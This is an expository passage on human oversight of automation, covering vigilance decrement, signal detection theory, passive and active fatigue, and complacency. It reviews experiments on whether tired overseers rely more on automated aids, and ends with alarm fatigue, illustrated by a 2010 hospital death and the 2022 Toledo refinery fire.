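An overseer who starts to miss faults may have become worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones, or may want more evidence before reporting a fault. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every case gives the overseer some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty cases give more on average, but some sound cases give as much as some faulty ones, so the overseer sets a cut-off and reports every case above it.

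Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them, and a higher c means a more cautious overseer. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an overseer starts a watch by catching 84% of faults and wrongly flagging 2% of sound cases, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.05 and a response criterion (c) of 0.53. An hour later, the hit rate is 74%. The false-alarm rate will have fallen to about 0.8% if the overseer has only become more cautious about flagging faults, or risen to about 4.4% if only sensitivity has declined.

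Most studies before 1980 found growing caution and little loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues then found that losses of sensitivity were common. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that people in modern experiments make almost no false alarms, so the rate can't fall further and growing caution shows up in the formulas as lost sensitivity. They tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals and sometimes showing them the names of other animals, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When they analysed only the responses to these two kinds of word, they found that people grew more cautious but did not lose sensitivity.

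People may also miss a signal because they have looked away or are thinking about something else. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of such lapses, lost sensitivity and growing caution in the same data. Another team applied their method to a larger data set and found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that rejecting all of them would go too far.

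The distinction affects what an employer should do. Telling overseers that the employer prefers ten false alarms to one missed fault may help someone who is too hesitant to raise an alarm, but it would not help someone who has stopped looking.

### Why people miss rare faults

Some caution is a sensible response to rarity. When faults are rare, most cases that look suspicious are sound. To make the fewest mistakes in total, an overseer should set

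c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of cases that contain a fault. With a d′ of 3, an overseer who follows this formula catches 78% of faults when one case in ten is faulty, 49% when one in 100 is, and 21% when one in 1,000 is. The overseer is equally alert in all three situations.

The formula weights a miss and a false alarm equally, but in oversight one is usually worse than the other. If one case in 100 is faulty and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is the midpoint, where the overseer catches 93% of faults and wrongly flags 7% of sound cases.

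Real observers behave much as the formula suggests. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the proportion of events that were signals from 2% to 36%, and both hits and false alarms rose as signals became more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated luggage for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in 100 did.

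The rarity of signals may also explain part of the decline over a watch. Craig (1978) analysed 30 published studies and found that people tend to expect too many signals at first, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Practice sessions encourage this mistake because they usually contain far more signals than the watch that follows. A reviewer who learns to check an AI system on examples full of errors could make the same adjustment at work. Some airports counter this adjustment by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which makes threats seem more common to the screener.

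### Why attention gives out

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why monitoring causes fatigue, each leading to different predictions: attention is a limited supply that runs down, a dull task lets the mind drift, or people stop trying when effort no longer seems worthwhile.

| Explanation | What declines | Effect of a more demanding watch | Effect of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | The supply of attention | Faster decline | Little lasting help |
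| Underload | Stimulation | Slower decline, if the demands are interesting | Helps if it makes the task more engaging |
| Effort not worth its cost | Willingness to keep trying | Faster decline unless the reward also rises | Marked recovery |

The depletion account fits the fact that people find watching hard. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they generally rate it as more demanding than mental arithmetic. In one three-hour comparison, stress hormones rose during a quiet watch as well as during a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals. But nobody has established what is being depleted. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (2021) notes that the brain uses nearly the same amount of energy at rest as during a task, so a literal shortage of fuel is unlikely.

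The best evidence on underload comes from asking people what they are thinking about. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), 16 volunteers supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire about where their attention was. They reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. When their minds were wandering, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, a common sign of lower effort.

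The effort account best explains sudden recoveries. In one of Mackworth's experiments, participants received a telephone message after an hour encouraging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. If their supply of attention had been exhausted, a few words of encouragement should not have restored it. Massar and colleagues (2016) found that people also performed better and stayed engaged for longer when rewards depended on how well they did. Bier and colleagues (2019) delayed drivers' fatigue by turning a drive into a game that rewarded good driving.

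Experiments with more demanding monitoring tasks do not settle the dispute. When one researcher asked people to watch three displays at once, their performance fell from the first signal. Other experiments with six to 36 signal sources found little or no decline over several hours. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover all the results. This seems right, because bored and overloaded overseers can both miss the same fault.

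### Laboratory watches and real ones

Critics object that experiments exaggerate the decline because the participants are usually beginners watching for a meaningless signal, with no consequences if they miss it. Teichner complained that most studies gave people too little practice and could not distinguish a loss of attention from a loss of motivation.

The most important difference for control rooms is how long the signal lasts. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays until somebody notices it. An operator has many chances to notice a tank that keeps filling, although noticing late can still be dangerous. The decline matters more for brief events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

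Still, the radar crews who prompted Mackworth's work were trained people doing a real job. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also describes soldiers who became slower to spot pop-up targets during three hours of simulated sentry duty. In the experiments with many signal sources, people whose performance did not decline were missing signals throughout. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much overseers get worse during a shift without overstating how much they miss.

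### Passive fatigue

Passive fatigue is the loss of alertness and engagement that comes from long monitoring with little to do. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, compared its effects with those of lost sleep. They tested 60 people in a driving simulator, half after normal sleep and half after just under five hours of sleep on average. In each half, some drove manually and others used an automated car that could ask them to take over. Trained raters judged their sleepiness from signs such as slow blinks and yawns.

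Rested people who drove by hand never went beyond light sleepiness on average. Rested people in the automated car reached an intermediate level after about 35 minutes. Among people short of sleep, half had reached that level after 25 minutes in the automated car, compared with about 40 minutes when driving by hand. With automation, rested people therefore became drowsy about as quickly as people short of sleep who drove by hand. Several people in the automated car closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep, including some who had slept normally.

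The sleep-deprived participants took part in the evening and the rested ones during the day, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of lost sleep from those of time of day. Participants also had no other activity and could wait for the car's signal to take over, which is closer to being a passenger than to active oversight. After the signal, the sleep-deprived group switched off the automation in 3.2 seconds on average and the rested group in 2.4, but this difference is too uncertain to rely on.

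A monitoring task can also reduce engagement without making people sleepy. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people who judged an autopilot's actions for about 90 minutes. The wait between actions varied from 8 to 92 seconds. After longer waits, people responded more slowly, moved their eyes less and held their gaze in one place for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not slow down.

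The experiment may have hidden some effects of time on task, because participants could take a break halfway through and the analysis of response times left out trials with no answer, where a serious lapse would show up. The eye measurements are also not ready for use as an alarm for inattentive overseers. The best prediction of whether a response would be fast or slow was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

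### Active fatigue and "AI brain fry"

Active fatigue comes from sustained high mental demand. An overseer who checks the work of several AI agents at once may suffer from it even though the agents do most of the work. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. Of those who used AI, 14% reported mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, these workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

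Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing Brain Fry Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) adds that workers with these symptoms reported 33% higher decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors. It attributes the greatest strain to constantly monitoring and correcting AI output. Bedard and colleagues also found that workers who used AI to replace routine tasks had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue. When AI takes over routine tasks, difficult judgements may make up more of the work that remains.

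These results are correlations between survey answers. Overworked people may use more AI, make more mistakes and feel more tired without AI causing the mistakes or the tiredness. Exhausted people may also remember their errors more readily. The question covered using, interacting with and overseeing AI together, so the 14% does not measure fatigue from oversight alone. Some of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on adopting AI. The survey is a reason to run experiments on people who supervise AI agents, but it does not show how many agents one person can safely supervise.

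### How complacency differs from fatigue

A complacent overseer may be alert and busy with other tasks. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh that showed this. People without flying experience used a flight simulator with three tasks: tracking a target, managing fuel and watching the engine gauges. They caught more than 70% of the faults when they watched the gauges themselves. They caught far fewer when automation watched the gauges and they had to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks by hand. This drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

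The group that also had two manual tasks seems to have moved its attention to them, since they needed constant work. Boredom can't easily explain the result, because the people who only monitored had the duller job and did better.

The drone experiment also suggests that complacency and mind wandering are separate problems. The autopilot made 27 mistakes at 67 groups of obstacles in one session and five in the other. Participants trusted the reliable version more, but their minds did not wander significantly more often. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

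Complacency and passive fatigue should respond to different remedies. A break may restore a tired overseer's alertness, but a complacent overseer could return and check as rarely as before.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a test driver behind the wheel to take over if it failed. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking down until about a second before the car hit her.

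The US National Transportation Safety Board ruled out fatigue as a factor. It found that the driver had been looking at a personal phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television programme, although the driver had told investigators she was watching the car's display. The board called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

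Distraction best describes what the driver did in the last few seconds. A vigilance decrement in the narrow sense fits poorly, because Mackworth's participants missed signals on a dial they were supposed to be watching, while this driver was looking away from the road. Her repeated glances down fit the definition of complacency, since a prototype on public roads needed much closer checking. She had driven the same route many times, so boredom could plausibly have led her to turn to a phone, but nobody measured her state of mind.

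Passive fatigue may have played a part even if investigators ruled out fatigue. They usually check a person's sleep history, working hours and time awake, none of which would reveal a loss of engagement that began after the car took over. A record showing that the driver's glances grew longer during each trip would point to passive fatigue, while one showing that they grew more frequent over weeks of uneventful trips would point to growing complacency. Uber already banned phone use while driving, but it had stopped putting a second employee in each car some months earlier.

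### Breaks, rotation and added tasks

Breaks have the clearest support. Shalev reports that when Mackworth gave people half an hour off after half an hour on his clock test, their performance recovered fully. Much shorter breaks can also help. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. On that schedule, each control room operator would spend about six minutes per hour away from monitoring. This would suit a process where an alarm can wait for 30 seconds, but not a car in traffic. These were laboratory tasks, so the right schedule for a control room is uncertain.

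Rotation turns one long watch into several short ones. EU rules, for example, normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review. Alternating half-hour watches would require twice as many people if those off watch had no other duties, and each handover could leave the incoming operator without the feel for the process that Bainbridge described. Moving an overseer from a dull screen to demanding desk work between watches may also replace passive fatigue with active fatigue. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes people who did four one-hour watches a day, with data entry in between, for three 12-hour days. They became more drowsy and strained over the days, especially when the data-entry load was heavy.

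Giving monitors an extra task has mixed results. When Mackworth's participants also had to wait for a telephone call, they did worse overall until it came. Other researchers found that making a watch more mentally demanding improved performance only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which performance fell again. Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest that entertainment in the car might keep drivers awake, but they did not test this. A task that keeps a person awake can also take their eyes off the road, as the Tempe crash illustrates.

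A more promising approach is to give part of the automated job back to the overseer for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned the engine gauges to manual monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and people caught more of the automation's failures after it took over again. The added work required them to look at the same gauges they would later supervise.

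## Whether tired people rely more on the machine

Many people who oversee automated aids work at night, when they are tired. A common argument holds that tired people save effort by checking the aid less, and so accept more of its mistakes. If so, lost sleep would cause complacency and automation bias as well as slow reactions.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a tired person can save effort by checking less, by neglecting some other task, or by ignoring the machine altogether. Tired people have done all three in experiments, and in the experiment that tested the argument most directly, they checked more.

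### Saving effort and the cost of checking

Some evidence supports the first premise. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue in the perception of task*, people who had not slept gave an unattractive refrigerator a lower quality rating than rested people did, and were less willing to buy it. They seem to have relied more on the shortcut of judging quality by looks. But misjudging a refrigerator had no consequences for participants, so the result may not apply to a control room.

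A second experiment had more mixed results. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* reports that when people chose between possible gains, lost sleep made them rely less on information that would identify the best option and more on information that would find a good enough one. They used as much information and took as long to decide as before. A tired overseer who behaved this way would look at as many readings but might settle for a less thorough answer.

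The second premise has better support. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who did not have to. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitude to AI best predicted their performance, with sceptics catching more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as an example of how a preference for mental shortcuts leads to automation bias.

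The extra work in this experiment came after a person had found an error, so the experiment shows that people avoid the effort of rejecting a suggestion, which is slightly different from avoiding the effort of checking it. Overseers often face both. A radiologist has to read the scan to find a mistake in an AI-written report, and then rewrite the report.

Time pressure also increases reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, a measure of how far people moved towards the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they were short of time. People with more professional experience relied on the advice less. The time-pressure result is weak evidence about tiredness, because tired people, unlike hurried ones, may have plenty of time to check the advice.

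### Advice that nobody can check

The clearest evidence that tired people follow advice more comes from an experiment with human advisers. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, kept 46 students awake all night and let another 50 sleep. The students then estimated the distances between pairs of European cities, saw an adviser's estimate, and gave a final answer. One adviser had supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 people on the task, and the other 52nd.

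The researchers measured reliance by how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A student who first guesses 400 km, hears 500 km from an adviser and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.43 among students who had not slept and 0.34 among those who had. The difference was larger for the weaker adviser, with weights of 0.34 and 0.22. For the stronger adviser the weights were 0.53 and 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

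The tired students may not have been wrong to do this. Their first guesses were off by 52% on average, compared with 46% for the rested students, although this difference could also be due to chance. The weaker adviser's estimates were off by 55%. Someone whose guesses are poor has good reason to take account of another poor guess, because the two errors partly cancel out. The tired students also gained more accuracy from the stronger adviser than the rested students did.

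The students could not look up a distance, so they could only decide how much weight to give the advice. An overseer can usually look at a gauge or a scan, and the argument about tired overseers depends on whether they bother to.

### A night in a simulated life-support plant

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey tested whether tired people rely more on an automated aid in Berlin in 2011, using the life-support simulation that Clegg and colleagues later used in the United States. Their 32 engineering students each did one session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and another between 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half did the night session first. Before the sessions, the students had four hours of training and passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its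 diagnoses.

Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked by hand in the first and last blocks and with the aid in the middle three. The aid named the fault for all students, and for half of them it also carried out the repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which showed its reading for ten seconds. The experimenters could therefore see exactly which readings each student had consulted.

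The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before giving a wrong one at the end of the fourth block of the second session. Half of the students encountered this first failure during the day and half at night.

| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated sleepiness, from 1 (alert) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average response on the vigilance task | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from the alarm to the first repair order, with the aid | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
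| Share of the readings needed for a full check that students consulted | 92% | 97% |
| Students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy participants took longer over each diagnosis and checked it more fully, and nearly all of them caught the mistake. Reichenbach and colleagues had thought that sleepy people might rely on the aid to save effort.

The daytime average of 92% combined two groups of students, which helps explain how a rise to only 97% at night could accompany such a large difference in errors. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on, and they consulted only about 62% of the necessary readings for that fault. The other nine consulted all of them. At night, checking stayed high throughout.

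While taking this extra care at night, students became slower at a side task as the session went on, even in the blocks with the aid. The task was to click on an icon whenever it appeared, about twice a minute, to confirm a radio connection. They also rated the night's work as more effortful. They did no worse at another side task, logging carbon dioxide readings every minute.

While it was available, the more automated aid best protected students' handling of faults at night. But when it was removed in the last block, the students who had used it took considerably longer to identify faults at night than by day. Students whose aid had only named the fault did not have this extra difficulty at night. An employer who compared the two aids on ordinary nights, when both were working, would choose the more automated one and not discover this disadvantage until it broke down.

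The main result rests on one wrong diagnosis per student. If tiredness made no difference, a split as uneven as 7 against 1 would occur about 4% of the time. If two more students had followed the aid at night, the resulting gap, or a larger one, would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a night without sleep doesn't make people much more gullible, but weaker evidence that it makes them safer.

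The students were also only moderately impaired. Their average response on the vigilance task slowed by 16 milliseconds. People struggling to stay awake may be unable to make an extra effort.

### More checking, but no better diagnosis

Clegg and colleagues found a similar increase in checking without keeping anyone awake. They tested people at either 5 a.m., near the body clock's low, or 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, especially before the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. When that diagnosis came, they took more steps to verify it than they had for correct ones, while the 5 p.m. group took the same number for both.

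But the early group's diagnoses were no more accurate. When the aid was wrong, only 17% of all repairs were right, and the time of day made no clear difference.

Training probably explains why the extra checks helped in Berlin but not in Clegg and colleagues' experiment. The Berlin students identified 92% to 96% of faults correctly when they worked by hand. Clegg's participants had learned the system from slides in 30 to 40 minutes and then practiced for five minutes. Without advice, they got only 66% of repairs right. An overseer who does not know what a normal reading looks like can check every reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

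Both experiments also used a conspicuous alarm to signal faults. Participants in the American experiment took their first diagnostic step after about 6.7 seconds at 5 a.m. and 6.8 seconds at 5 p.m. Because of the alarm, they didn't have to notice the faults themselves, and pooled experiments suggest that tiredness most harms simple monitoring and noticing.

More careful diagnosis could not make up for a large loss in monitoring and noticing. Suppose a rested overseer succeeds 90% of the time at each of the four steps (monitoring, noticing, diagnosing and intervening), and so deals with 66% of faults. If tiredness cuts success at monitoring and noticing to 75% each, the overseer would deal with only 56% of faults, even with perfect diagnosis and intervention.

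A separate test in the same study had no such alarm. Participants had to keep a moving target centred, manage fuel pumps, answer radio calls and watch for changes in lights and gauges. They noticed 85% of the red warning lights in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning. The decline appeared only when the tracking task was hard. Their performance on the other tasks did not clearly change, and neither did their detection of the other two kinds of signal. The effect on the red light was large, but some of it could be due to chance because there were so many comparisons.

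### Hockey's compensatory control model

The British psychologist Robert Hockey proposed a theory that fits much of this evidence. In his compensatory control model, people keep comparing how well they are doing with how well they want to do. Tiredness or stress can open a gap between the two. If the goal matters enough, they put in more effort, which keeps performance up but feels unpleasant. Otherwise they lower the goal or abandon it, as *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* explains. Hockey first wrote about stress and high workload, but according to *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, he later accepted that the model could also explain fatigue.

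The model predicts that tired people will protect whatever they regard as their main task, that this task will feel harder, and that less important tasks will suffer. The Berlin results were close to this. Participants became better at checking the aid, which was part of their main task, but slower at confirming the radio connection, which was a side task.

In 1998, Hockey and two colleagues found a related pattern when 16 people ran a simulated process after normal sleep and after a night without any. Losing sleep did not harm their performance on the main task. It led them to use simpler strategies and do worse on side tasks, but only when they used the version of the interface that gave them less control. People who felt more strain had often kept up their performance better.

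Tired people tended to gather less information about the process in the earlier experiment, but more in the Berlin one. The model can account for both results by assuming that people regarded gathering information as essential in one experiment and optional in the other. Because it can explain either outcome afterwards, it is of limited use for predicting what a particular overseer will do.

The warning lights provide a better test, because participants in earlier work with the same set of tasks had rated watching the lights and gauges as boring and as the least important task. At 5 a.m., performance declined on part of that task.

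If the model is right, an overseer's priorities matter more than tiredness alone. A control-room operator whose only job is to deal with faults may check more carefully when tired. Someone who reviews an AI system's output between other duties, and whose manager counts only those other duties, may drop the checking first.

### Navy sonar operators after a day and night awake

Students in a laboratory may try harder than people doing a familiar job. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested US military personnel whose job is to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. The 36 people analysed stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. An aid circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed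 some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the Navy keeps secret.

Each operator did one of the first two sessions without the aid. All of them used it in the last two sessions.

| Measure, with the aid | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 80.5% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
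| Trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The operators worked faster when tired, taking 73 minutes on average in the last session compared with 103 when rested. Even if they were saving effort, they found as many targets as when rested and did not accept more of the aid's mistakes.

Smith and colleagues think this is more likely due to expertise and practice than to the aid. The evidence does not support crediting the aid. Rested operators found about as many targets without it as with it. No one worked without it at night, so there is no direct comparison for the tired sessions. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, however, operators kept up their performance through a similar night with no aid.

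The last measure in the table shows how well operators' confidence distinguished correct detections from false alarms. A score of 0.75 means that, given a random correct detection and a random false alarm, the operator was more confident in the correct detection about 75% of the time. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart. The score fell because tired operators became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct detections stayed about the same.

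This matters wherever someone else acts on the overseer's confidence. The Navy uses that confidence to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. A hospital might ask for a second opinion only when the first reader is unsure. Under that rule, fewer of tired readers' mistakes would get a second opinion, even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

Operators' trust in the aid fell during the night, but their acceptance of its cues did not clearly change. An employer who surveyed operators about their trust would therefore learn little about how much they relied on the aid. Tiredness may not explain the fall in trust, because the tired sessions always came last, when operators had had more time to see the aid make mistakes.

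### Two hours of supervising drones

Passive fatigue could also change how much people rely on a machine. *Fatigue, automation and autonomy*, a review of research on driving and drones, describes fatigue and automation as affecting each other. An overseer who starts the day rested may still rely on the machine differently after watching it for two hours.

Ryan Wohleber and colleagues tested this with 131 students who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The researchers kept the workload low to produce passive fatigue. In one task, software marked the tanks it identified as enemies in a photograph and used those markings to recommend whether to authorise a strike. Students then confirmed or overruled the recommendation. In another task, the software counted green diamonds on a map, and students confirmed the number or chose a different one. The software was right 87% of the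 time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

The researchers expected students to agree with the software more as they tired. Agreement showed no clear trend on the diamond task. On the harder tank task, students agreed with the software less as time went on, especially when it was unreliable. Their engagement with the work fell sharply over the two hours.

Students agreed with the software less, but they did not check its advice better. Those with the less reliable software became less accurate at judging tanks from about 45 minutes into the session, and recovered only in the last 15 minutes, when they could see it was nearly over. They also let more images time out without an answer. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that students came to see judging the software's advice as one more task, and ignored the advice to save effort.

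The students may have agreed with the software less often simply because they stopped paying attention, rather than because they grew to distrust it. The tank task had only two possible answers, so someone who clicked at random would agree with the software half of the time, while someone who judged every photograph correctly would agree 60% or 87% of the time, depending on the software. An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer who often overrules an AI system is alert.

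### AI-assisted colonoscopy late in the day

Evidence from hospitals reflects real work but is harder to interpret. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths while withdrawing a camera through the bowel. The standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen.

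In *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Association Between Time*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reanalysed two trials with 1,780 patients in Wuhan, China. They compared the earlier part of each morning and afternoon with the later part. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of the earlier patients and 5.7% of the later ones. With AI, the figures were 23.0% and 22.1%. They conclude that AI may prevent the decline.

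However, the AI group combined different systems. One marked growths, and another monitored how fast the doctor was withdrawing the camera. With the marking system alone, detection fell from 25.3% to 14.7%. After adjustment for differences between patients, this fall could still be due to chance, but the result gives little reason to think that the marks prevented a decline. Detection held steady with the speed monitor alone and rose from 27.8% to 35.4% with both systems. A plausible reason is that doctors hurry towards the end of a session, and software can mark only the growths the camera passes over.

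A study in Montreal seems to contradict the Wuhan result. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract by Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), compared the first three procedures on a doctor's daily schedule with later ones across 1,700 colonoscopies. Without AI, adenoma detection was stable, at 39.4% in the early procedures and 40.9% in the later ones. With software that marked growths, it fell from 49.9% to 39.9%.

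The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. With marking software alone, detection fell by about ten percentage points in both hospitals. Among doctors who worked without AI, detection fell in Wuhan but not in Montreal.

Neither result looks like doctors relying more on the software as they tired. If they had followed its marks more often and still shown it the same amount of bowel, they would have kept most of its benefit, but in Montreal the benefit disappeared. Huang and colleagues suspect that doctors had stopped responding to the alerts. Neither study reports which marks the doctors dismissed, so this is a guess.

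Time of day is also a poor measure of tiredness. Neither study recorded how the doctors had slept, and neither assigned patients to earlier or later slots at random. In Wuhan, fewer of the later patients had come for routine screening. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a small study of two doctors, found no significant change in adenoma detection with AI in either the morning or the afternoon. It also mentions reports of better colonoscopies in the afternoon, perhaps because some doctors work only an afternoon shift or are more alert later in the day.

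### One bad night and months of night shifts

The experiments in which tired people checked carefully all covered a single night or an early morning. Participants knew they could soon go home to bed, and they may have made an effort for a few hours that they could not keep up for a month.

The Berlin and American students had also just heard that the aid could be wrong. An overseer at work may have heard that warning years ago and seen thousands of correct recommendations since. The Berlin students had seen only 36, which was enough for nearly half of them to follow a wrong one during the day. Employers can repeat the warning or make an aid fail on purpose during training, but these experiments do not show how long the resulting caution would last on a night shift.

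The most serious doubt is whether people who sleep too little for weeks would know to take extra care. The students in Berlin felt sleepy, and Reichenbach and colleagues think they checked more to make up for it. In the two-week experiment by Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept four or six hours a night soon stopped feeling much sleepier, but their lapses kept increasing. If feeling tired prompts the extra checking, an overseer in a second week of short nights might check less than someone who has been up all night, yet be about as likely to miss a signal. Testing this would require an experiment that cut people's sleep for weeks and then had the aid give a wrong diagnosis.

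## Alarm fatigue and approval fatigue

Rested, well-trained overseers may still stop responding to alarms because they have learned that most alarms need no action. Researchers call this alarm fatigue. Approval fatigue is the same change in people who are repeatedly asked to approve an automated system's actions. Neither is ordinary tiredness or the mental exhaustion that some workers report from supervising AI tools. Sleep does not cure either one, because a nurse who has learned that a monitor's alarms are usually false will still expect false alarms after a night's rest.

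*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient whose death in an American hospital made the news in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

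### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a system makes 100,000 checks and 1 in 1,000 involves a real fault. That gives 100 faults and 99,900 normal checks. An alarm that catches 95% of faults and sounds falsely on 5% of normal checks will go off 95 times for a fault and 4,995 times for nothing. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 4,995) = 0.0187

or about 1 in 54.

The alarm is still informative. A check that triggers it is almost 19 times as likely as an average check to involve a fault, and the chance of a fault when it doesn't go off is only about 1 in 19,000. But the overseer responds to about 53 false alarms for each real one. An alarm that caught every fault would only reduce that to about 50. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, while still catching 95% of faults, would reduce it to about 5.

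Manufacturers have good reason to accept false alarms, since a missed emergency is usually worse. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they deliberately set hospital alarms to go off too easily. This can be sensible for each alarm on its own but still leave a nurse with more alarms than anyone could answer. According to *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, people in psychology experiments quickly learn to ignore or respond slowly to alarms that are mostly false.

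### Alarm floods and the Toledo refinery fire

Even correct alarms can overwhelm a control room operator. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle them. Industry guidance usually puts the limit at ten alarms in ten minutes. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) describes 20 to 100 in ten minutes as hard to cope with, and warns that above 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system.

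On 20 September 2022, a flash fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. In *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) counted 3,712 alarms at one control console between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. that day, or about one every 12 seconds. After 7 a.m., only two ten-minute periods fell below the threshold for an alarm flood.

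A leak had shut down part of the refinery that morning, and the problems spread. At 5:41 p.m. a control-room operator opened a valve to relieve a drum that was filling up. This sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, to a tower that was handling only vapour. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a second drum, which normally held fuel gas for the furnaces.

The second drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. An operator radioed the workers outside at 6:17, after 55 alarms in seven minutes. The brothers were trying to drain the drum as fast as they could when they released naphtha onto the ground, and the vapour caught fire at 6:46.

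By then the control-room operators could no longer work out where the liquid was coming from. The console's most frequent alarm was a clue, because it signalled high flow along the route the naphtha was taking. At 6:30 it went off 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7:04. One operator recalled "feeling very overwhelmed" as the alarms came in.

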